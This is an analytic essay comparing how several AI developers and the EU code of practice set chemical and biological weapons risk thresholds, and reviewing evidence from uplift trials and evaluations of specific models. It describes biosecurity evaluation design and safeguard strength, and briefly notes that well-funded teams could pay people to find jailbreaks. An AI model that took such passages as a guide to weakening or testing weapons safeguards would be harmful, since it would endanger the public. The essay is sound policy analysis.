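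Suppose a team has no such specialist, and a model takes her place in designing and deploying a new pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19. The model crosses the threshold under the May wording but not under the February wording, which requires damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

The revision therefore made the threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another, so "clarification" is the wrong word for the change to the text. It is partly plausible that Anthropic intended a clarification, because the February heading already read "Novel" and Anthropic may always have had new agents in mind. But that does not explain why the required harm fell from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level, and the system card gives no separate reason.

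The more important change is that helping existing experts no longer counts by itself. In 2025, Anthropic gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as an example of what the upper threshold covered. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic writes that it is uncertain how far the model may accelerate weapons development by people who already have expertise. This uncertainty would have mattered a great deal under the 2025 policy, which required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under the current definition, speeding up these people's work counts towards CB-2 only if the model also substitutes for expertise they lack.

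Anthropic's claim about its past arguments is better supported. It had decided that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, fell short of CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. A team would hire a leading specialist for these abilities, so a model that lacks them cannot replace one, however much harm the weapon might do. This argument carries over partly because it is stronger under the new definition. Under the old wording, a team with its own experts could supply the judgement and still get significant help from the model.

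### Safeguards for each threshold

In 2025 Anthropic tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of measures against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. CBRN-3 required ASL-3. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 and planned to explain later what ASL-4 involved. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

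Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies among the attackers that ASL-3 security was meant to stop. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with similar resources, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

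Anthropic never added the promised details of ASL-4 to the policy. In version 3.0, it said that fixed lists of controls for future capabilities had proved "overly rigid". It also divided its safeguards into what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

| | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
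|---|---|---|
| **CB-1** | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users, and security against theft | Make a strong case that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| **CB-2** | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make a similar case for threat actors generally, to a standard that even well-resourced and well-staffed ones could not reliably defeat |

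Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation for CB-1 continuously, though it offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. It makes no such prediction for CB-2. Its plan for CB-2 guarantees protections that cover more of the ways someone might use a model to develop a novel weapon, but these need only be as strong as those for CB-1. For the industry, Anthropic recommends stronger protections, with security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

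The difference matters because Anthropic left the most capable attackers out of ASL-3's limits when it expected the model to be of little use to them. That reason no longer holds at CB-2, where a model is by definition useful to well-resourced teams. Leaving these attackers out is still partly defensible, because having a few million dollars and some good biologists does not make a team capable of stealing a model from Anthropic's servers. But the same team could pay people to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards.

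According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October 2026 the company completed a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties on its biological classifiers from April to September. This should help Anthropic fix weaknesses before others find them, but outperforming hundreds of bounty hunters does not show that a determined, well-funded team would fail.

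Anthropic would not be obliged to stop anything if a model reached CB-2. Its current commitments to delay development in certain competitive situations apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Under the earlier 2025 policy, Anthropic could not go ahead with a model that reached the upper threshold until it had at least described the required safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level still carries an instruction to halt, which OpenAI interpreted narrowly for Astra.

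Outside readers disagree about how binding Anthropic's new plans are. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* treats the ASL-3 protections at both thresholds as commitments that hold regardless of what competitors do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. GovAI's description fits CB-1 fairly well, because the protections exist and Anthropic applies them by default to new models at the public frontier. The CB-2 plan binds Anthropic less, because it does not specify how much stronger than ASL-3 the protections would need to be.

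## Meta, Google DeepMind and the EU Code of Practice: other ways to divide the same risks

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta considers both skill and novelty, but it also considers the impact of the weapon, which gives experts with known agents their own category. Google DeepMind sorts people by their resources and attacks by the harm they do. The EU's code of practice lists two ways a model can increase the risk and ties neither to a level of skill.

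### Meta's three outcomes

In the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) starts from the disasters it wants to prevent, which it calls catastrophic outcomes. It then works out "threat scenarios", the ways in which people might use a model to bring them about. Three of the outcomes concern chemical and biological weapons, and Meta's labels for them are unrelated to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2:

- **CB 1:** people of low or moderate skill gain access to known biological and chemical weapons of medium impact.
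- **CB 2:** highly skilled people gain access to high-impact biological weapons "with capabilities equivalent to known agents".
- **CB 3:** highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities.

Meta's CB 2 covers experts working with known agents, a case OpenAI stopped covering when it dropped its Medium level. OpenAI had thought the added risk in this case was limited, but an agent can be known to science and still be too hard for most scientists to make. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, failed to make a biological weapon even with a trained virologist.

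Like OpenAI, Meta includes an outcome only if it is "net new". Meta therefore implies, by listing CB 2, that even skilled groups cannot readily produce the most damaging known agents. The same criterion may explain why Meta has no outcome for skilled people with known agents of medium impact, since many skilled people could presumably make such agents already.

Meta also distinguishes weapons by impact, a third dimension that the grid lacks. Every outcome must be catastrophic, with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects", so even a medium-impact weapon has to be very destructive. But Meta does not define medium or high impact, either by a number of deaths or by examples, so two assessors who agreed about what an agent does could still disagree about which outcome it belongs to.

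Meta also uses "novel" in a narrower sense than OpenAI. In one of the scenarios for CB 2, a well-resourced group of experts improves a medium-impact agent until it matches a high-impact one. That exact agent may be new, but Meta groups it with known agents because it has no capabilities that they lack. CB 3 requires "significant new capabilities". OpenAI's example for Critical is a new agent that matches the most dangerous existing ones. Under Meta's wording, that agent would belong in CB 2.

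### How Meta rates a model

Meta's risk levels are moderate, high and critical, but it does not rank the three outcomes this way. In the 2025 version, the levels depended on how much the model helped with any of the scenarios. A model was critical if Meta could not mitigate the risk and the model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without it. It was high if it gave significant uplift but did not enable a scenario, and moderate if it did neither.

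A model that uniquely enabled amateurs to make a known weapon of medium impact would therefore have received the same rating as one that uniquely enabled experts to make a new and more harmful weapon. Meta uses skill, impact and novelty to decide which dangers to look for, while OpenAI uses skill and novelty to set a model's rating. An advantage of Meta's approach is that nobody has to judge whether amateurs with known agents are a greater danger than experts with novel ones. But if a CB 3 weapon could kill a thousand times as many people as a CB 1 weapon, it seems odd to wait until a model gives the same amount of help with either before responding.

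Meta's outcomes are also hard to tell apart in testing. Meta gives examples of the abilities a model would need for each scenario, and PhD-level expertise in the relevant field appears under all three outcomes. The examples are the same for upgrading an existing agent and for developing a novel one, namely that expertise and the use of biological design tools. CB 1 differs mainly in that the model must also be able to explain technical material to non-experts.

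These are only examples, and Meta withholds the full details partly for security reasons. Still, a test of the listed abilities could not distinguish a model that helps experts only with upgraded agents from one that also helps them with novel agents. This matters little for Meta, which would rate both models the same, but more for OpenAI, which would rate only the second Critical.

### What Meta kept in 2026

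Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document in April 2026. Meta called it "significantly updated and more rigorous", but it kept all three outcomes, with the same combinations of skill, impact and novelty. Meta also changed two details that its change log doesn't mention.

CB 2 now covers chemical weapons as well as biological ones. CB 3 is still limited to biology, so no outcome specifically covers a new chemical weapon developed by an expert. If the weapon only matched an existing high-impact agent, CB 2 would probably cover it. If it had significant new capabilities, it would fit neither description exactly, even though it might be worse.

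Second, Meta rewrote one of the two scenarios for CB 1. The 2025 version concerned small groups of low or moderate skill who could consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. The new version concerns groups who learn to "increase the potential impact of otherwise low-impact attacks". For example, a model could help them use a crude agent more effectively without improving the agent or teaching anyone to make it. OpenAI's High level applies to novices who "create" known threats, so it less clearly covers this kind of help.

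Meta also changed how much a model must help with a scenario to reach a threshold. The main standard is now whether the model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model is high risk if deploying it could do this, and critical risk if even continuing to develop it could. A model is also still critical risk if it uniquely enables a scenario in a way that Meta cannot mitigate. Meta used to hold back high-risk models, but it may now deploy them once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

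The new standard has a large effect on CB 3, which covers a group with extensive resources that can "meaningfully accelerate" its development of a novel agent. The model needs only to be a material factor in the acceleration. Saving an expert team several months of analysis that it could have done itself might be enough for Meta, but it would not be enough for Anthropic, whose CB-2 threshold requires the model to replace a scarce specialist. Meta therefore defines novelty more strictly than Anthropic but requires less help from the model.

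Meta's baseline for measuring this help is less clear. In the 2026 version, an outcome is net new if people could not achieve it *without* general-purpose AI. But Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. If the experts in each study already use last year's model, CB 2 could remain on Meta's list even as each study found only a small uplift.

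### Google DeepMind: resources and the scale of harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, has two levels for CBRN weapons. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", measured against a baseline without generative AI. The company added a lower Tracked Capability Level in April 2026, which covers the same actors but attacks that could cause significant rather than severe harm.

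Neither level distinguishes known agents from novel ones. Helping someone produce a new virus counts the same as helping them produce an old one if the two would do equal harm. Google DeepMind assesses uplift in "reference scenarios", some of which may involve novel agents, but its framework does not describe the scenarios.

Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels differ in the scale of harm and in their safeguards. At the critical level, the company must make a safety case before releasing a model externally, and it recommends a specific level of security for the model's weights. At the tracked level, it needs no safety case but must still judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind therefore bases its response directly on severity, whereas OpenAI approaches severity through the actor's skill and the agent's novelty.

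"Expected harm" also covers more than the damage from one attack because it includes probability, as in the formula of Anterola and colleagues. It could rise because more amateurs succeed with a known agent or because one specialist makes a worse one. An assessor would not have to decide in advance which is more serious, but would have to estimate quantities for which evidence is limited. Google DeepMind gives no figures for "severe" or "significant" and acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

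Google DeepMind classifies actors by their resources, whereas OpenAI classifies them by skill. A virologist with a doctorate and no money is therefore a low-resourced actor on Google DeepMind's scale but an expert on OpenAI's. If a model helped her make a known agent that could do severe harm, it could reach Google DeepMind's critical level without reaching either of OpenAI's levels. A very well-funded team is outside both of Google DeepMind's levels, although Meta's CB 3 is about such a team. The well-resourced team in Anthropic's framework could fall inside or outside Google DeepMind's levels, because Google DeepMind does not say where "medium" ends.

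In discussing security, Google DeepMind indicates why it concentrates on these people. It expects low- to medium-resourced actors to gain the most CBRN uplift, and it thinks they are unlikely to have the means to steal a well-protected model. It is plausible that uplift is greatest for such actors when the agents are known, since a rich programme can already hire people who know how to make them. This is less obviously true for novel agents, because a funded team with its own laboratory may be best placed to act on a model's new design. Google DeepMind leaves out novelty and so applies the same assumption to both.

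### The EU code: lower barriers or greater impact

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed this would be about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

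CBRN attacks are one of the systemic risks that the code specifies. A model can increase this risk either by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also applies these two criteria to cyberattacks in a sample framework based on the code.

The two alternatives closely resemble Sandbrink's lower barriers and higher ceiling of harm, but the code, unlike OpenAI, does not link the first to novices and the second to experts. A "malicious actor" can have any level of skill, and an attack can have a greater impact because the agent is new or because someone has found a better way to spread an old one.

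The code's description therefore covers all four cells of the grid. Even an expert can face a barrier to entry, since a specialist in one family of viruses may not know how to work with another. It is less clear that a model lowers a barrier to entry if it only speeds up work she can already do. In cases of doubt, the code directs companies to interpret its list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm. On that basis, the faster work should count if it makes an attack significantly more likely or more damaging, which is close to Google DeepMind's test of expected harm.

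The Frontier Model Forum says a model crosses the companies' shared threshold if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that *low-skill* actors need to create a biological threat. This corresponds to the code's lower barriers, but only for low-skill actors. Unlike OpenAI's High level, the Forum's description does not limit the threat to known agents.

Companies that sign the code must define and justify their own tiers of risk and outline the safeguards each tier would require. The code sets no capability thresholds itself, which leaves a lot to each company's judgement. OpenAI's governance document, for example, puts at least minor help to experts in its lowest tier, though significant help to experts could increase the risk the code describes. A signatory must assess CBRN risk as a whole, but it can decide that one cell of the grid does not need a separate tier.

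### Where each document's thresholds fall

All five documents in the table cover novices with known agents and at least some experts with novel ones. They differ much more on novices with novel agents and experts with known ones. The table uses the current OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds and Meta's 2026 version. It omits OpenAI's separate route to Critical through unaided production. "Novice" includes Meta's moderately skilled actors, and the Google DeepMind entries apply only to people with low to medium resources.

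| | Novice, known agent | Novice, novel agent | Expert, known agent | Expert, novel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | High | None | None | Critical, if highly dangerous |
| **Anthropic** | CB-1 | CB-1 by its definition, though its heading is "non-novel" | None, though CB-2 probably covers enhanced agents | CB-2, for a well-resourced team |
| **Meta** | CB 1, for medium impact | None | CB 2, for high impact | CB 3, for high-impact biological weapons |
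| **Google DeepMind** | Tracked or critical, depending on harm | Tracked or critical, depending on harm | Tracked or critical, depending on harm | Tracked or critical, depending on harm |
| **EU code** | Covered, but no level set | Covered, but no level set | Covered, but no level set | Covered, but no level set |

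## Deciding whether a model helps with known agents

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that reasons at length before it answers, and rated it Medium for chemical and biological threats. The Decoder reported that OpenAI chose this rating because it found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but judged that people without their expertise could not use it to create one.

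OpenAI had much better evidence about the experts than about everyone else. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published in December, gave the finished o1 the same rating. Most of the published figures are for o1, though o1-preview performed similarly on several of the tests. Biologists with doctorates compared the model's answers to long questions about biological threats with other experts' answers, and judged the model's answer more accurate in 75% of comparisons and easier to carry out in 80%. Six biologists also worked on such questions for a week with the model's help. All six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, and two said it significantly helped them find information they would not have found online.

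For non-experts, OpenAI relied on the argument that creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills and that its models cannot replace those skills. None of the ten tests it listed had a novice use the model. The argument is plausible, since a chatbot cannot do the bench work, but the model might still teach someone who can, as some of OpenAI's own results suggested. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that people rarely write down, o1 beat the median expert's score of 57%, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

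OpenAI's January 2024 study of GPT-4 tested biologists and students on written tasks. OpenAI found that the model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Part of the difference between the groups could come from refusals, because only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

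Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has no Medium level, so OpenAI's findings about o1-preview would no longer count towards any rating. OpenAI's decision about known agents now depends on whether a model helps novices, the group about which it had the least evidence.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to report that it could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help novices. It applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy required the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

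Anthropic designed most of its tests with this rule in mind. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes two kinds of test. Some tests can rule a threshold out, because a model that does badly on them lacks a necessary ability. Others can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but they are harder to run and typically involve trials with people. Anthropic prioritized ruling the threshold out, and its results for the lower threshold were mixed.

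| What the test measured | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of people's written plans, relative to plans made without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| The model's own work on two long virology tasks, with five attempts | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% counts towards a crossing | 83% and 72% |
| Questions on laboratory research in four areas | Human level in all four | Human level in three |
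| Virology questions with images | The expert average of 22.1% | Above the line, as was the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons that the model answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Only the first of these tests involved novices, and they did no lab work. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. All participants made critical errors.

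The result was 2.53 times the control group's score, which was on the acceptable side of Anthropic's line, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was reasonable, because the result was 7 points below the 70% score that would have reached the line, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points on either side of each group's average.

No model could have reached the upper line of five times the control group's score, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times that. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a gain of 80 percentage points, was also impossible to meet because the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could have reassured Anthropic or left it uncertain, but it could not have shown by Anthropic's own standard that the model created significant additional risk.

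Deloitte's specialists also questioned the model over three days. They noted substantially greater risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, and critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes, so its evidence about known agents was almost entirely biological.

Anthropic had reasons for the decision besides the tests. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided after its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next frontier model stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready and to improve them in use. It also said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

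Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial from 2024 in which eight people did basic biology procedures, some with an earlier Claude model and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. A task that people can do without help cannot show how much a model would help them with a harder one. The result does count slightly against OpenAI's argument about o1, because it suggests that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people assume.

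### ChatGPT agent

In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said the company was worried about the replication of what experts already know. This fits the word "known", which OpenAI had added to its High threshold two months earlier. Help with known agents is also what a developer can most easily test, because experts know how to make these agents and can write questions with correct answers to mark a model against. It is much harder to find out whether a novice could act on a correct answer.

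A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks, and treated it as High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, nevertheless thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

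OpenAI's reason was that its previous models had already been close to High, and that a series of improvements could take a model across the threshold even if each one looked minor. This is a good reason not to judge a model only against the last one, but it does not establish where the threshold is or that this release was the one that crossed it.

The written tests did not establish this either. On virology troubleshooting, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, and every model in the comparison, including GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. Since GPT-4o had already passed this test, passing it could not justify a higher rating for ChatGPT agent. On questions about errors in laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than its predecessors but remained below the median expert's 42%. Its clearest advantage was in finding and combining published information. SecureBio,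 a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard literature-search questions that OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

The most direct evidence about novices was expert opinion. OpenAI had seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity use a version of the model without refusals for three to five hours each and estimate how much it would help people at different skill levels. They thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The specialists were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

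These people do not fit clearly into the grid. A graduate student with laboratory experience has more than the basic background OpenAI requires of a novice, but does not yet have the doctorate that usually marks an expert. If the specialists were right, ChatGPT agent gave the most help to people OpenAI does not mention in either level. OpenAI could treat them as unusually capable novices, but then a High rating would not show that a typical novice benefits.

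The system card reports no trial with novices, either at a desk or in a laboratory, which was normal for the industry. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), published the same month, compares seven developers and lists Anthropic's planning trial but none for the other six. It presumably considers only recent models, since OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before.

OpenAI soon made the same decision for GPT-5, whose system card treated the version that reasons before answering as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent". By then, developers were running out of written tests that could show a model was below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk and clearly outscored the human experts. A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model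 that can't answer the questions can't give a novice the answers, but a high score doesn't show that a novice would succeed with the model's help. As scores rose, a developer that relied on these tests would eventually have been unable to rule out High, whether or not its models helped novices.

I think precaution was still the right choice in both cases. Unnecessary safeguards cost a company some money and block some legitimate questions, while missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe. But precaution makes the rating less informative. A High rating can now mean either that a model enables novices to make known agents or that its developer cannot rule this out, and outsiders have to read the system card to know which.

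### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about novices came after these decisions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, which it describes as the largest and longest of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, funded the trial. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study with these two organisations, so this is very probably that study.

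The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological fields and roughly fit OpenAI's definition of a novice. About a third came from other sciences, engineering or mathematics and better fit Anthropic's broader description. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five laboratory tasks that together represent producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. None involved making a dangerous pathogen.

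Hong and colleagues gave 76 participants internet access but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start, and GPT-5 from August. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, but a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

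The low success rates also made the trial much less informative than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore much stronger evidence against the large improvement they had planned for than against a moderate one.

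Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with the models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, but this did not lead more of them to finish.

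In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or moderately reduced success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

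For the whole core sequence, the same analysis gives an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed alone, more than 15% would succeed with a model at the top of that interval. An assessor could reasonably call that meaningful help, so the trial does not show that these models were below the High threshold.

### From written plans to bench work

The laboratory results are less alarming than Anthropic's planning trial, in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Even the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The comparison is rough because the planning trial graded written plans, while the laboratory trial counted successes and let participants choose among several models. But it supports Anthropic's warning that a written trial is a weak proxy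 for real attempts, and suggests that the planning trial overestimated how much the model helps.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why strong written scores did not lead to much success. One is that novices cannot tell when a model is wrong and don't know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect answers on one of the core tasks, and participants who used them requested the right materials no more often than those who didn't. The other is that participants did not get the most out of the models, since they had only four hours of training in using them and 40% never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching it.

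Anthropic's test of weapons knowledge used the model's own answers in place of those from a novice using the model. This assumed that a novice could get everything the model knew out of it and recognise when it was right. The laboratory trial suggests that novices in 2025 could not do this.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that make its success rates hard to apply. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real novice would not have these advantages and would probably succeed less often. But the participants could work for only four hours a day, could not study at home and had no one to ask. A determined person with a year to spare, like the attacker Anthropic assumed in its 2025 policy, might do considerably better.

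The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it cannot establish how much the models of 2026 help novices. After it ended, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, and both companies' models have become better at tasks with many steps. Novices may also have become better at using AI. The uplift could now be much larger than 1.4. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or the effect of models connected to specialised tools or automated laboratories.

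Experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask precise questions, so a model that does well on written tests may be more useful to them than to novices. OpenAI concluded in 2024 that o1 helped experts but not novices, and its specialists later expected people with laboratory experience to gain the most from ChatGPT agent. Developers use written tests to decide whether a model helps novices with known agents, but the tests may be better evidence that it helps experts with them, a case OpenAI no longer rates.

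## Deciding whether a model helps with novel agents

As of November 2026, Anthropic had not judged that any of its models crossed CB-2, its upper threshold. The judgement was fairly easy for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published on 7 April. Two experts in chemical defence found the model useful but incapable of novel insights, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card. In June, Anthropic called its judgement on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models, and in September it was still somewhat uncertain about Mythos 5.1.

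Anthropic treated both of these later models as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold, largely as a precaution. It wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether either model passed that threshold, and that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. Its tests on known agents could hardly provide that evidence. On virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, compared with an expert average of 22.1%. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than two older models, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers.

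### Helping a team or replacing its specialist

In its summary of the June findings, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it also judged that the model did not cross CB-2. Both can be true because a model now crosses CB-2 only if it can replace the rare specialist a team lacks, from design to deployment.

Suppose, for illustration, that a well-funded team with a world-leading specialist has a 10% chance of developing a new weapon, and a similar team without one has a 1% chance. A model that raises these chances to 20% and 3% has significantly helped both teams. But it has not replaced the specialist, because the second team's 3% chance is still far below the first team's 10% chance without AI.

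Anthropic expected roughly this kind of help. It thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams' work on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". The February wording required only significant help to threat actors. Given this finding, Anthropic could hardly have judged that threshold "not crossed", unless it doubted that the weapons would do far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording had been in force for about two weeks, and Mythos 5 was probably the first model for which the choice of wording could have changed the result.

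One of Anthropic's reasons fits even the new wording poorly. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 does not substitute for "most forms of world-class human expertise", but might now do so in a few areas. CB-2 does not require a model to replace most kinds of specialist. A team might need only one, and the model could be enough if that specialist's field were among those few areas. Anthropic therefore has to rely on its other argument, that the team would still fail at another step between design and deployment.

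### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic used six main kinds of evidence for its CB-2 decision. Some tested whether the model could help produce something new, and others tested whether it could do what a skilled specialist does.

| Evaluation | Design | Result for Mythos 5 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists in biological and chemical defence, including a panel from Deloitte, develop scenarios with the model | Chemists rated its help at or near specialist level, and two biologists rated it at or above a knowledgeable specialist | Mainly expert skill, though reviewers also commented on novelty |
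| Chemical uplift trial | Seven chemists with doctorates use the model, and three use only the internet | Moderate uplift | Novelty, because the trial concerned novel agents |
| Biological uplift trial | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, plan a catastrophic scenario | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan | Whether a team can plan every stage |
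| Tabletop exercise | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, have 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Mainly whether the model replaces specialist knowledge |
| Sequence design | The model predicts how well unfamiliar genetic sequences work and designs better ones | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people on both parts | Expert skill on new data |
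| Viral shell prediction | The model predicts which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | The best of the models tested | Expert skill on new data |

Anthropic considered the tabletop exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have crossed CB-2. Two of the three specialists were world-leading experts in the disease or in resistance to it, and generalists with the same model still produced better plans. This result is closely relevant to CB-2 because it suggests a team with the model may not need to recruit the specialist.

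But with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance about one time in five, even if all the teams were equally skilled. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much the model helped. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody timed a team working without it. The teams planned a defence for a crop but did not have to build or test it.

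The two automated tests are more precise, but what they measure is further from what the threshold describes. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In the design test, the model had to produce sequences that were not in the data, but the task specified the goal and how to score success. A scientist who wants to develop a new agent must first decide what to aim for and which ideas deserve a year of work, and neither test measures this. Anthropic calls both tests early indicators of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for novel design.

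The tests also provide little evidence of where the threshold lies. On shell prediction, every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat the specialised model that Anthropic used as a reference, so passing no longer distinguishes a worrying model from its predecessors. Anthropic was more impressed that Mythos 5 stayed accurate when given potentially misleading training data, which had made several earlier models less accurate, and took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

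Anthropic may have underestimated what the model can do on sequence design. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of access to computing tools and a million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A million tokens would cost far less than a few hours of a specialist's time, and a well-funded team would pay for more. Mythos 5 improved on most of the measures when Anthropic allowed it 24 hours and two million tokens and showed it reports on earlier attempts.

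### Why Anthropic decided against CB-2

Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses that people noticed while working with Mythos 5. The first was that it rarely suggested anything reviewers considered novel, although it reliably combined and extended published work. When it did suggest something novel, reviewers needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation. In the biological uplift trial, all five teams settled on the same class of agent.

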